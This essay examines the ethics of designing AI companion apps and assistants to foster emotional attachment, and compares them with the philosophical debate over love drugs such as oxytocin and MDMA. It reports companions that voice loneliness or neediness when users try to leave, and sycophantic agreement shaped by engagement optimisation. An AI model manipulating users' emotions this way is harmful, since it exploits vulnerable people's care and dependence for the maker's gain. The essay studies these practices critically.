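# The Ethics of Engineering AI Products to Create Emotional Bonds with Users

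## How AI products create emotional bonds

Some companies sell AI programs as friends, confidants or lovers, and design them so that customers grow attached to them. Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user a companion that adapts to the user's tastes and refers to earlier conversations. Character.AI and Chai offer casts of invented characters. *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, a philosophical overview of the field, groups these products as "Social AI", meaning conversational agents that companies develop and market mainly to meet social needs. They are more often called companion apps. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are sold for information and work, but many people confide in them too.

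Before there were AI products designed to create emotional bonds, ethicists asked when it is right to use drugs to create or strengthen love between people. A company that designs such a product also sets out to change what someone feels toward a particular person or character. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what attachment is and how software can create it.

### What attachment is

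In psychology, "attachment" has a narrow sense. John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, thought it worked something like a thermostat. A child keeps track of how available a protective figure is, and when danger or separation pushes that below a set level, the child goes looking for the figure. Later researchers extended the theory to adults. Four features identify an attachment. The person seeks closeness to the figure, turns to it for comfort when upset (a "safe haven"), draws from it the confidence to go off and do other things (a "secure base"), and suffers when it is gone ("separation distress").

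Bowlby's collaborator Mary Ainsworth drew a stricter distinction between attachments and other affectional bonds, and Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, want researchers who study bonds with machines to keep it. In Ainsworth's account, an affectional bond lasts over time, is with a particular individual whom no other can replace, matters emotionally, and brings both a wish for contact and distress at forced separation. It is an attachment only if the person also finds security in it, so a close friendship can be an affectional bond without being an attachment.

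Companies and researchers measure engagement, trust, habit and emotional dependence, all of which are easily mistaken for attachment. Engagement is time and attention spent. It is a poor guide to attachment, since early studies found that infants did not reliably single out the person who did most of the feeding and washing. Trust is an expectation that something will perform. Khan and Blagrove criticise a robot study for claiming "social bonds" based on one question about closeness. The participants who called the robot a stranger or an acquaintance were mostly those whose robot had malfunctioned, so the answers may have reflected only its reliability. Habit differs from attachment because a habit can form without a partner. In one 21-day trial with 183 people, word games were more habit-forming than a daily chat with an AI companion. Emotional dependence is reliance on a bond that persists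 although it harms the user or displaces better sources of support, and many attachments do not involve it.

A slightly looser definition of attachment than Ainsworth's is enough for ethical purposes. Attachment here means a lasting tie to a particular figure, shown by seeking it out, taking comfort from it and being distressed at separation. An emotional bond with an AI is an attachment of this kind to a product or character, whether or not the program feels anything in return. This definition omits Ainsworth's criterion that the figure serve as a secure base, because that is the hardest to demonstrate and a company's responsibility for a customer's grief hardly depends on it.

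### Companions as targets of attachment and of care

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School makes the fullest case that users really do become attached, examining each of the four marks of attachment. The evidence for closeness includes interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked or talked with it every night before bed. In a survey, Replika users rated their companion closer than anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users placed ChatGPT below every human relationship. On separation distress, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, and less only than the loss of a pet. Their expected disappointment was not noticeably higher, which suggests that they were imagining something other than a broken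 product. On the safe haven, experiments found that talking with a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, about as well as talking with a stranger. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the weakest. It comes mainly from a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university.

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine qualities that people otherwise find in separate attachments. Other people respond and empathise, but they judge and are not always available. Pets are patient and present, but they do not understand what their owners tell them. Celebrities seem to have inner lives, but they cannot answer. An AI companion responds, is always available, validates the user, appears to empathise and have a mind, and does not seem to judge. De Freitas argues that attachment theory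 therefore predicts an unusually strong response.

This part of the argument claims more than the data support. The comparison rests on De Freitas's own classification of typical cases, and the features may not add up in this way. The rankings put AI companions above other technologies and close friends, but below family and pets. Khan and Blagrove are more sceptical. They agree that no current human–robot relationship has passed the tests for attachment, because hardly anyone has run them. All thirty studies in one review relied on subjective measures, and sixteen lasted less than a day. Yet they accept that some observations meet several of Ainsworth's conditions. Bomb-disposal operators have turned down an identical replacement robot and asked for their own to be repaired, and people have grieved over discontinued companion apps. The evidence suggests that some users form lasting bonds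 with particular AI characters and find it painful to lose them, but the deeper security function of attachment remains unproven.

The more original half of De Freitas's account concerns users' care for the chatbot. Psychologists describe a system that makes people seek protection and a caregiving system that moves them to protect someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. Celebrities rarely activate the caregiving system, but a chatbot character can say that it is lonely. A user who leaves then loses a source of comfort and also abandons a character that seems to need them. De Freitas suspects that this helps explain why some users withdraw from other people, since caring for the character leaves them with less care to give others. He thinks older people who have lost family or pets, and adolescents, are likely to be most exposed. These are only predictions so far, but one is easy to test.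 If the account is right, displays of distress should keep users engaged longer the more attached they already are.

### The features that build a bond

A bonding feature is a design choice that makes attachment more likely. The most basic is a stable persona with a name. People become attached to a particular someone, and a program that answered in a different voice every day would not give them one. Users often supply the persona themselves. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed Americans who use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. It found that 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality. A name alone is weak evidence of attachment, since people also name their robot vacuum cleaners.

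Memory gives an AI persona a shared history with the user. Replika stores facts about the user and brings them up later, so that conversations can continue where they left off. ChatGPT gained a similar function mainly to make it a better writing tool, but *Ethics at the frontier* points out that the stored context also deepens the relationship, including through shared understandings about when to use emojis. Khan and Blagrove warn that memory makes it easy to fake a bond with one particular partner. A program that greets users by name and recalls their history will look like an irreplaceable partner, yet a company could copy the persona into another system. Khan and Blagrove would want evidence that this agent, and no other, changes something measurable in the user's body, such as the response to stress.

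Constant availability matters because people often need comfort when their friends are asleep. Fatigue, illness, pain and alarm all activate the attachment system, and they can occur at any hour. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that users also need not fear annoying the program with frequent contact, as they might with even a patient friend.

Simulated emotion, such as expressions of sympathy or delight, encourages users to treat a program as having an inner life, even when they know it is a program. *Ethics at the frontier* distinguishes sincere attributions of feeling from playful ones, like those people make to a stuffed toy, and many users seem to fall somewhere between the two. One user said of a Replika companion, "He is real to me," just after acknowledging that it was an AI. In De Freitas's experiments, AI companions reduced loneliness mostly by making users feel heard.

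Friends grow close partly by telling each other increasingly private things. Designers can reproduce this progressive self-disclosure by writing a character that shares invented fears or childhood memories, to which users respond with their own. The exchange is unequal because only the user risks exposing real secrets. In the Elon survey, 39% of respondents had told an AI things they would not tell other people.

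Agreement and praise make the conversation pleasant and remove the risk of rejection. Of the same respondents, 55% said that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. Replika can also start conversations, and an unprompted greeting can seem like a sign that someone has been thinking of the user, in a way that a reply cannot. The greeting is also a phone notification that brings the user back to the app.

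When an AI companion appears to need its user, it triggers the user's instinct to care for it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations and could not work out how to provide for it if they ever stopped talking. Other users have written of feeling guilt and shame for "abandoning" a companion by leaving the account idle. Some apps express this kind of need just as the user says goodbye.

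Support for most of these mechanisms comes from theory and user reports. The strongest experimental evidence concerns overall conversational style rather than individual features. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that markers of attachment grew over four weeks among people who talked with models steered toward relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a social or emotional bond.

### Bonds that makers intend, keep or stumble into

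A company's responsibility for an emotional bond depends partly on how the bond formed. Companion apps are usually meant to create one, and a companion that nobody became attached to would be a failed product. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) describes companions as designed "for attachment, not just engagement".

In other products, the bond begins as a side effect of pursuing another goal. A company might train and test its chatbot to increase the number of returning users, notice that the most attached users return most reliably, and change nothing. An engineered bond is one that a maker intends, or foresees and keeps because it serves the maker's aims, so the term covers bonds with this chatbot as well as with companion apps. Knox and colleagues list optimising for engagement among the probable causes of harmful traits in companions, and cite Xiaoice, a very popular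 chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2014, as a system whose developers explicitly did this.

A bond can also arise without anyone intending or foreseeing it. Developers commonly train assistants on people's judgements of which reply is better. If people favour warmth, sympathy and agreement even slightly, training strengthens those tendencies, and the model may end up acting as if it were seeking a relationship with the user. Attachment then grows out of ordinary use, such as when someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to, and finds the answer kind. It is unclear how much attachment develops this way, since people can prefer agreeable replies without forming a lasting bond.

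A bond that a company did not originally engineer can become engineered if the company learns that users are attached and chooses to keep the features responsible because they are good for business. By 2026, the maker of a popular assistant can hardly claim not to know that users become attached. It can still defend keeping the assistant's warm manner if it does so because users are better off with it, but outsiders would find that motive difficult to check.

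### How attachment pays

Companion apps earn money in three main ways, and each rewards attachment a little differently. Subscriptions depend on renewal, and attachment makes customers less willing to cancel because leaving an app like Replika feels like losing a person, not just a tool such as a spreadsheet program. But the company doesn't necessarily want endless conversation, because it pays for the computing power behind every reply while the subscription fee stays the same.

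In-app purchases let a company charge for the relationship piece by piece. *Falling in Love With a Chatbot*, a 2026 commentary by Frances and Noorily in Psychiatric Times, describes closeness that "deepens through payment" and grief among users who lose a partner to a paywall. Linky AI took in about $700,000 from such purchases in one month, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. Advertising rewards time spent in the app most directly, since users who stay longer see more advertisements. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Americans spent roughly 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025, DatingNews reports, and the figure for 2026 is 705 million.

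AI companion apps earn little relative to how often they are downloaded. Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in $120M in 2025* (2025) reports that mobile companion apps earned $82 million in the first half of 2025 and had been downloaded 220 million times. Most people who download one must therefore pay little or nothing. The income comes from a minority who stay and spend, and the most attached users are probably heavily represented among them.

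### How many people use AI for companionship

Estimates of AI companion use vary widely because surveys measure different things. The Elon survey classified 27% of American adult internet users as AI companion users in May 2026, but it counted anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement or personal advice in the previous six months. Of that group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of internet-using adults. Frances and Noorily give a far higher figure for romantic use, saying that about one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a partner. Some of the difference may be because their figure includes people who have ever tried this, not just those who did so recently, but the lower figure is the safer guide to current use.

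More people use chatbots for emotional support than for romance. One in ten US adults uses them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share is one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

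Survey figures on teenagers' use of AI for companionship vary widely with the wording of the question. A 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which De Freitas cites, found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. That autumn, the Pew Research Center asked the same age group about particular uses and found that 12% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports from Pew's data that only 9% had ever used Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT, so it is very unlikely that most of the 72% were companion-app users.

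Adults, too, bring their feelings to general assistants in far greater numbers than to companion apps. Among Elon's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. This is a minor use of the assistants. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, which is still more than 45 million a day. On De Freitas's evidence, though, the users who rank an AI above their friends are those of Replika, a companion app.

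## The case for and against drugs that strengthen love

The debate about love drugs began in the journal Neuroethics, where Savulescu and Sandberg (2008) argued in *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage* that couples should be free to take drugs that strengthen their love for each other, and that many would have good reason to. A love drug here is any substance taken to create or strengthen lust, attraction or attachment between people. This includes a shared bottle of wine, and it can also cover Viagra or an antidepressant if the drug helps a couple stay close.

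Savulescu and Sandberg began with the British divorce rate, which at the time implied that about two in five marriages would end in divorce, typically after about 11 years. They offered an evolutionary explanation. They estimated that when life expectancy was around 30, at least half of all pairings would have ended within 15 years, usually because one partner died. A capacity for bonds lasting fifty years would have brought little reproductive advantage, so human biology may be poorly suited to them. This is speculative, and the similarity between 11 and 15 years may be a coincidence. The ethical question does not depend on this explanation, because love fades in many couples whatever the cause.

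### Lust, attraction and attachment

Savulescu and Sandberg took their account of love from the anthropologist Helen Fisher, who divides it into three systems that evolved for different purposes. They then matched each system with the chemicals thought to drive it and with substances that might alter it.

| System | What it does | Chemistry | Possible ways to alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lust | Makes people seek sex with any suitable partner | Sex hormones | Testosterone, pheromones |
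| Attraction | Narrows interest to one partner | Dopamine, adrenaline, lowered serotonin | Stimulants, pheromones, perhaps oxytocin |
| Attachment | Keeps a couple together | Oxytocin, vasopressin, perhaps the stress hormone CRH | Oxytocin, vasopressin, MDMA and similar drugs, perhaps CRH |

Any one of the three can change without the others. Testosterone, for example, increases sexual desire in men and women, but people who took it in trials did not report more romantic passion or a stronger attachment to their partners. *The Case for Using Drugs to Enhance Our Relationships (and Our Break-Ups)*, an interview republished by the psychedelics research organisation MAPS, notes that Fisher's scheme is only one of several overlapping biological theories of love.

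Most of the debate is about attachment, so it focuses on oxytocin. This hormone controls labour contractions and the release of breast milk, and it also carries signals in the brain. Earp and Savulescu write in *Love Drugs* (2020) that, roughly, oxytocin and the related hormone vasopressin help an animal recognise its partner, while dopamine makes that partner's company rewarding.

Savulescu and Sandberg suggest that CRH may produce the misery of separation, so increasing its effect could keep a couple together by making absence hurt more. They note that this might also cause depression and anxiety. A drug could therefore strengthen attachment without making the relationship more enjoyable.

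### What the vole experiments found

The best evidence that oxytocin can create a bond comes from the prairie vole, a small rodent. Biologists who trapped wild voles kept catching the same pairs of prairie voles together, but usually caught montane voles alone. *But What Behavior?* (2026) recounts how this observation led to a laboratory measure, the partner preference test, in which a vole lives with a mate and then chooses between that mate's company and a stranger's.

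Williams and colleagues used this test in *Oxytocin administered centrally facilitates formation of a partner preference* (1994). They removed the ovaries of female prairie voles and implanted small pumps, some of which released oxytocin into the brain. Each female then spent six hours with a male. Mating normally speeds up bonding, but females that received enough oxytocin came to prefer their male without mating, while those that received only artificial brain fluid did not. Oxytocin had no such effect when the pump released it under the skin, and a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor cancelled the effect.

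Vasopressin had a similar effect in males. In the experiment that most impressed Savulescu and Sandberg, researchers made meadow voles, a promiscuous species, monogamous by inserting the prairie vole's gene for a vasopressin receptor into their brains.

Later work has made oxytocin look less central. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to create three lines of prairie voles, each with a different mutation that left them without a working oxytocin receptor. They housed each animal with a normal mate for seven days. Males and females of every line preferred their partners to strangers, much as ordinary voles do. Mothers without the receptor also raised some of their pups, whereas mice without it lose whole litters because they cannot release milk.

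Berendzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with earlier work. Voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another route to bonding, although the researchers found no sign of this in the oxytocin and vasopressin systems. Or the drugs in the earlier experiments may also have acted on other receptors. Oxytocin can act through a vasopressin receptor.

Neither explanation refutes the 1994 result. A love drug could work as long as extra oxytocin strengthens bonds, even if bonds can also form without oxytocin. But if the second explanation is right, researchers who thought they were adjusting the oxytocin system were also adjusting something else, which makes their results a poor basis for designing a drug.

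Follow-up studies suggest that the receptor affects how quickly and exclusively prairie voles bond. In Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, ordinary females preferred their partner after six hours together and ordinary males after five days. Animals without the receptor showed no preference at those points, but females did after a full day and males after a week. Females without the receptor also remained friendlier to unfamiliar males after bonding than ordinary females did.

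Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded activity in prairie voles' nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Females without the oxytocin receptor were less sociable than normal when they first met a male, while males without it were more sociable with females. Over time, however, the females' brains came to respond normally to their partners. The receptor seems to matter more for friendship than for pair bonding. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*, female voles without it struggled to make friends with other females and quickly lost track of them in a group.

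### Oxytocin and MDMA in people

Researchers mostly give people oxytocin through a nasal spray, and a few early results seemed directly relevant to couples. In a Swiss experiment, the spray lowered couples' stress and made their communication more positive while they argued. In another experiment, oxytocin led men in relationships to stand further away from an attractive female experimenter, but it did not have this effect on single men.

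The best-known finding concerned trust and came from an economic game. One player, the investor, decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenter triples the sum, and the stranger decides how much to send back, so the amount the investor sends is a measure of trust. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the pioneering study, by Kosfeld and colleagues, in which investors who had inhaled oxytocin sent more than those who had not.

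The review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that by 2015 six studies had failed to replicate this finding. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, tried twice to reproduce a different result that had been among the largest in the field. They gave participants an envelope for their confidential information and measured trust by how far open the participants left it. Oxytocin made no significant difference in either attempt. The original trust study's senior author then joined a large replication with a plan registered in advance. Declerck, Boone and colleagues, who discuss the work in *Oxytocin and Trust*, concluded in 2020 that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

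Their data hinted that oxytocin might affect unusually distrustful people, and several of the same researchers have now tested that directly. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (2026), Vogt, Bengart and colleagues gave oxytocin or a placebo to 359 distrustful men in an anonymous trust game. Oxytocin increased trusting behaviour by roughly 15%. This preregistered result is much better evidence than the small studies that made oxytocin famous, but it applies to a narrower group. It also concerns money sent to a stranger, and people can trust a stranger without being attached to them.

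Earp and Savulescu accept much of the criticism. They quote a leading vole researcher's judgement that most published findings on nasal oxytocin probably "do not represent true effects", and advise readers to treat individual results with caution.

The argument for MDMA (ecstasy) rests on what people feel while taking it. Savulescu and Sandberg report that it makes people more sociable and emotionally open, reduces anxiety and creates a desire for closeness, possibly by releasing oxytocin. Therapists have used it to develop patients' emotional communication. Savulescu and Sandberg conclude only that it is "not implausible" that such drugs could deepen a couple's bond. When newspapers took this as a recommendation, Earp, Savulescu and Sandberg replied in *Should you take ecstasy to improve your marriage?* (2012) that they had not advised anyone to take illegal drugs and wanted clinical research.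 Feeling close for an evening might help a couple resolve a quarrel, but it isn't evidence that they will be more attached a year later.

The philosopher Peter Herissone-Kelly (2022) thinks much of the human research has this problem. In *The Evidence for the Pharmaceutical Strengthening of Attachment*, he argues that attachment is a settled disposition to think about, feel about and behave toward someone in certain ways. People remain attached to their partners even while asleep or absorbed in a logic problem, when they feel nothing for them. A drug could therefore intensify someone's affection for an afternoon without changing their attachment.

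He applies this to two kinds of study that supporters of love drugs cite. In one, brain regions rich in oxytocin receptors became more active when people looked at photographs of their partners. He says the natural explanation is that the people were already attached and their attachment produced the activity. In the other, the spray made attached men keep their distance from another woman. This might show a stronger attachment, but it might equally show a passing surge of affection or a passing feeling of attachment. To show that the attachment itself had grown stronger, a researcher would have to show that it had become more durable, which a single laboratory session cannot do.

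Herissone-Kelly's conclusion is narrow. He accepts that the voles formed real attachments, and he does not rule out a study that would demonstrate the same in people. Such a study might give couples in counselling either oxytocin or a placebo for several months and follow them for years. But couples can stay together for money or children, so researchers would need to measure more than whether they separated.

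### Freedom, wellbeing and duty

The liberal argument depends least on the science. Savulescu and Sandberg extend John Stuart Mill's idea that people should shape their own lives to couples, and call this "marital autonomy". Two people who want to take a drug together to feel closer are making a choice about their own relationship, much as they do when they go to counselling or open a bottle of wine. Savulescu and Sandberg say there is no morally relevant difference between these methods, because all of them act on the brain. Even someone who sees a difference could think the couple should be free to choose. But both partners must agree, which can be hard to ensure when one wants the drug much more than the other.

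Savulescu and Sandberg give wellbeing as the reason to take love drugs, which is a separate matter from the right to take them. Happily married people tend to be happier, and supportive relationships are associated with lower blood pressure, less depression and longer life. Much of this evidence is correlational, and some of the causation must run the other way, because healthy and cheerful people find it easier to stay married. The same evidence suggests that people who never married are happier than those who have separated or divorced. The benefits come from good relationships, so they aren't a reason for a couple to prolong a bad one.

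Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2012), in *Natural Selection, Childrearing, and the Ethics of Marriage (and Divorce)*, argue that some couples may have a duty to take love drugs. One of their arguments is that people who vow at their wedding to stay together for life have a duty to make every reasonable effort to keep that vow. Taking a safe, cheap and effective drug might one day count as a reasonable effort if other measures had failed.

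The version they develop at length concerns parents:

1. Parents should protect their children from harm, other things being equal.
2. The breakdown of a marriage harms the children.
3. So parents should try to preserve and improve their relationship.
4. In many cases, they can do this only with the help of drugs alongside methods such as counselling.
5. So in those cases, parents should take the drugs.

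They add that nobody should be forced to do so. They also exclude violent marriages and accept that a suffering parent may sometimes be justified in leaving, even if leaving makes the child worse off.

The second premise is harder to establish than it looks. Children of divorced parents do worse on many measures, but the quarrels that led to the divorce may have caused the harm. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents whose parents were unhappily married functioned about as well as those with happily married parents, and better than those whose parents had divorced. This suggests that divorce does some damage of its own, although unhappy couples who divorce may also differ from those who stay together. Earp and colleagues call the study inconclusive, and add that parents should protect their children from harm whether it comes from conflict or from divorce. That is true, but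 it changes what the argument supports, because if the conflict does the damage, some parents could meet their duty by separating peacefully.

The fourth premise is even weaker. Earp and colleagues compare love drugs with antidepressants, which can lift a patient's mood enough to make therapy and changes in daily life possible. A love drug might likewise get a couple through the worst of a crisis so that counselling could begin to work. But the comparison depends on the drug having a demonstrated benefit, so at present it supports only a duty to consider such a drug if one is ever developed.

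Immanuel Kant held that there can be no duty to love, because nobody can love at will. Savulescu and Sandberg reply that people can make love more likely even though they cannot command it, as they already do when they dim the lights. People could therefore have a duty to try, but would not be blameworthy if the attempt failed.

### Maintaining love and creating it

Many people accept a drug that sustains love but are uneasy about one that starts it. Savulescu and Sandberg argue against this distinction with two cases. John and Betty have been in love for ten years when John becomes mildly depressed, loses interest in her and grows withdrawn. He takes an antidepressant, and their love survives. Jack and Gill are not in love. They have a child after an accidental pregnancy and intend to stay together for the child's sake, but Jack's depression prevents him from falling in love with Gill. If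 he takes Prozac, he may fall in love with her. Savulescu and Sandberg say that Jack has the same reason as John to take a pill, and that it seems just as acceptable for him to do so.

They are probably right about Jack, but his case is weak evidence about creating love with a drug, because both men are treating depression. Herissone-Kelly, in *Controlling Love*, calls this a "ground-clearing" exercise, since the medicine removes an obstacle and lets love develop on its own. If Jack falls for Gill, it will be because of what she is like. Antidepressants can also hinder love. *The Brave New World of Chemical Romance*, a Nautilus interview about *Love Drugs*, notes that they can reduce libido, and that less physical intimacy may weaken a couple's bond.

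A better test leaves out the depression. Suppose John is well but his feelings for Betty have faded, and he takes a drug that strengthens his attachment to whoever he spends time with. Jack is also well, has never loved Gill, and takes the same drug. After ten years with Betty, John probably remembers why he loved her, and he may want to feel that way again. Jack knows he would like to love the mother of his child, but the drug would have attached him just as firmly to someone else.

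The difference between established and new relationships matters mainly because people in established ones tend to know whether they suit each other, and their bond is already based partly on who the other person is. But couples can have or lack these things however long they have been married. Two people entering an arranged marriage who already know and like each other might have a better case for a love drug than a couple who have despised each other for a decade.

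Savulescu and his co-authors have since moved toward the cautious view. Earp and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they wanted to help existing love last, and that a potion that created attraction from nothing could lead to inauthentic relationships. Replying to readers, Sandberg distinguished couples who discover that they cannot stand each other's habits or outlook, and so are responding to something real, from couples whose feelings fade through no fault of either partner. He would offer a drug to the second group.

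The distinction is good, but couples would struggle to apply it. Sandberg himself observes that people invent plausible reasons for feelings that have a biological cause. A husband who complains about his wife's outlook might only be losing his attachment to her. Or he might take a drug for a supposed chemical problem when the trouble is her outlook.

The animal evidence also fits the cautious view poorly. The voles in the 1994 experiment formed a preference for a male they had known for six hours, and later studies found that the oxytocin receptor matters most in the first hours and days. The females' greater friendliness to strangers suggests that the receptor also helps protect a bond once formed, but none of this shows that oxytocin can restore affection after ten years. The evidence is more informative about creating attachment, which is the use the ethicists are least willing to defend.

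### Bonds that are bad for the people in them

A drug that acts on the brain's reward systems might be addictive. Savulescu and Sandberg treat this as an important but practical concern, and say that people would have to use love drugs in ways that prevent addiction. That is a reasonable condition for approving a drug, but they do not explain how to meet it. Even a drug that caused no craving could leave a couple reliant on it, if their love would fade and their relationship would fail once they stopped taking it. In their response to critics of *The Medicalization of Love*, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu discuss the view of the philosopher Hichem Naar. He would not want a drug that was constantly necessary in this way, but is more open to one that helped a partner become willing to listen and spend time together.

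A drug might also attach someone to the wrong person by creating an illusion of shared values between people who have little in common. Savulescu and Sandberg answer that this objection applies only to starting a relationship with a drug, since established couples already know each other. But people change, and partners sometimes discover after years that one of them wants children or has been lying about money. A drug that made such a discovery easier to ignore would harm established couples too.

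In the worst case, a love drug keeps someone in an abusive relationship. Savulescu and Sandberg imagine a couple who agree to take love drugs and stay together even though the husband beats his wife. They propose that both partners must choose the drug freely and with full knowledge of its foreseeable effects, and that the relationship itself must be good.

Savulescu and Sandberg draw on three theories of wellbeing to judge whether a relationship is good. The first counts only happiness. The second counts the satisfaction of informed and freely formed desires, and the third counts things that are valuable whether or not someone wants them, such as knowledge, friendship and the use of one's talents. They favour combining all three, and apply the result to Joan, who takes a love drug to tolerate her husband Peter's promiscuity. If both of them want the marriage and enjoy it, and Joan is free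 to use her talents and keep her friends, they call it a good relationship. If Peter stops her from having friends or children and the marriage is a prison, the drug only prolongs a bad relationship.

The verdicts are plausible, but two parts of the test are unreliable here because the drug can change the answers. If it works, Joan will be happy with Peter and may sincerely want to stay, so even a marriage that traps her would score better on happiness and perhaps on desire. Only the third part, which asks whether she still has friends and uses her abilities, would reliably reveal the problem. It would be safer to ask Joan what she wants before the first dose, and again after a break long enough for the effects to wear off.

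In *The Medicalization of Love*, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2014) retell a story about a psychiatrist who asks a patient how her antidepressants are working. She says she feels much better and that, although she is still married to the same alcoholic, he is now tolerable. It is unclear whether the pills have helped her or have removed her reason to leave. The philosophers Diana Aurenque and Christopher McDougall argue that when a woman's attachment to a violent partner keeps her with him, the first response should be to alert the authorities and put her in touch with social and legal services, before anyone considers altering her feelings.

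### Medicalization, and changing people instead of circumstances

Medicalization means starting to define and treat a part of life as a medical matter. The sociologist John Evans thinks love should not be medicalized. Doctors have a poor record here. Psychiatry classed homosexuality as an illness until the 1970s, and some religious communities still try to "cure" it. Kristina Gupta, another critic, worries that people in non-monogamous relationships would feel pressure to medicate themselves into monogamy. Drug companies would also profit from inventing disorders. *The Medicalization of Love* imagines a few, including "adultery proneness syndrome" and "hypoactive love disorder".

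Earp and colleagues reply that medicalization can also do good. It turned epilepsy from a spiritual affliction into a treatable condition, and it helped turn abortion from a crime into a medical procedure, even though pregnancy is not a disease. They would separate treatment from diagnosis, so that doctors could help a struggling couple without declaring either partner ill. In their example, John and Lisa are in counselling to improve their communication. Their counsellor explains the research on oxytocin and its risks, screens them both, and gives them oxytocin spray during sessions with their informed consent.

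This scene is hard to object to, partly because it contains so many safeguards. John and Lisa have a counsellor who is not selling anything, and they are still working on the relationship by talking. A company that sold the spray directly to unhappy couples would have different incentives. Earp and Savulescu found Amazon already listing products such as OxyLuv, which one self-described researcher had tested and found "consistent with tap water". Earp and colleagues expect public scepticism, patient groups and regulation to limit such abuses. These have sometimes worked, as when homosexuality was removed from the list of disorders, but only after long campaigns.

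The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes a different objection, which better regulation would not resolve. He argues that people want love for its own sake, and that anyone who treats it as a way to lower blood pressure misunderstands what kind of good it is. In their response to critics, Earp and colleagues doubt that love has always had this status, since many societies have regarded it with suspicion. They also think people can value something for its own sake and still use medicine to obtain it, as they do with happiness. The second reply is stronger. A couple may go to counselling or take a drug simply because they want to love each other again. Nyholm's objection applies to a doctor who prescribes love to improve a patient's heart health, but not to this couple.

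The remaining worry is that love drugs would change people when their circumstances should change instead. A couple may be unhappy because they work opposite shifts, cannot afford childcare or live with one partner's parents. If a pill makes this bearable, employers and governments have less reason to act. Savulescu and Sandberg answer that how well a life goes depends on the natural and social environment, psychology and biology, and that people should change whichever they have most reason to change. They accept that counselling or social reform may be safer, more effective or fairer. Where none of these is true, they see no reason to rule out changing biology.

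This principle is sensible, but couples rarely have every option. A couple cannot reorganise the labour market, so the pill may well be their best available choice. If thousands of couples reason this way, each can be right while the working hours that strain their marriages stay the same. That is a reason to press for better conditions as well, but it doesn't justify refusing the couple help.

The principle also requires evidence that a drug works, and Savulescu and his colleagues now make more modest claims about this. Herissone-Kelly observes that their earlier papers defended using substances such as oxytocin, whereas their work since 2020 has concentrated on MDMA and psychedelics in relationship therapy. They argue only that researchers should find out whether MDMA and psychedelics are safe and effective for this purpose.

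## Whether the arguments about drugs apply to product design

Savulescu and Sandberg appeal to consistency when they claim that counselling, wine and a love drug do not differ morally because all act on the brain. A company could defend its companion app the same way. If people may strengthen a bond with wine or a pill, it is unclear why they may not do so with a chatbot that remembers them.

The table below gives the argument for the pill on the left and the same argument for a bonding feature on the right. Savulescu and Sandberg wrote about couples and biological treatments, so the right-hand column extends their argument to something they do not defend. Their argument also needs steps 1 and 4, which they do not state.

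| Step | Love drug | Bonding feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Couples may use therapy, massage or wine to strengthen their love. | People may use therapy, massage or wine to strengthen a bond. |
| 2 | These methods work by changing the brain. | These methods work by changing the brain. |
| 3 | A love drug also works by changing the brain. | A chatbot's memory, persona and warm manner also work by changing the brain. |
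| 4 | Methods that differ only in their means deserve the same moral verdict. | Methods that differ only in their means deserve the same moral verdict. |
| 5 | So couples may take love drugs. | So people may use bonding features, and companies may build them. |

Step 3 is true of anything that changes how someone feels, whether or not it affects oxytocin. Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar, accepts this even though he thinks drugs and conversation differ morally. In *Moral Enhancement*, Focquaert and Schermer (2015) quote and endorse his remark that every intervention, including talk therapy, begins as a physical process in the brain.

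But threats and lies also act on the brain. A shared mechanism rebuts the objection that love drugs are wrong merely because they are biological, but it does not show that a method is acceptable. The argument therefore depends on step 4, the parity claim that two ways of changing a mind deserve the same moral verdict if they differ only in their means. This claim applies to few real methods, because most differ in other ways too.

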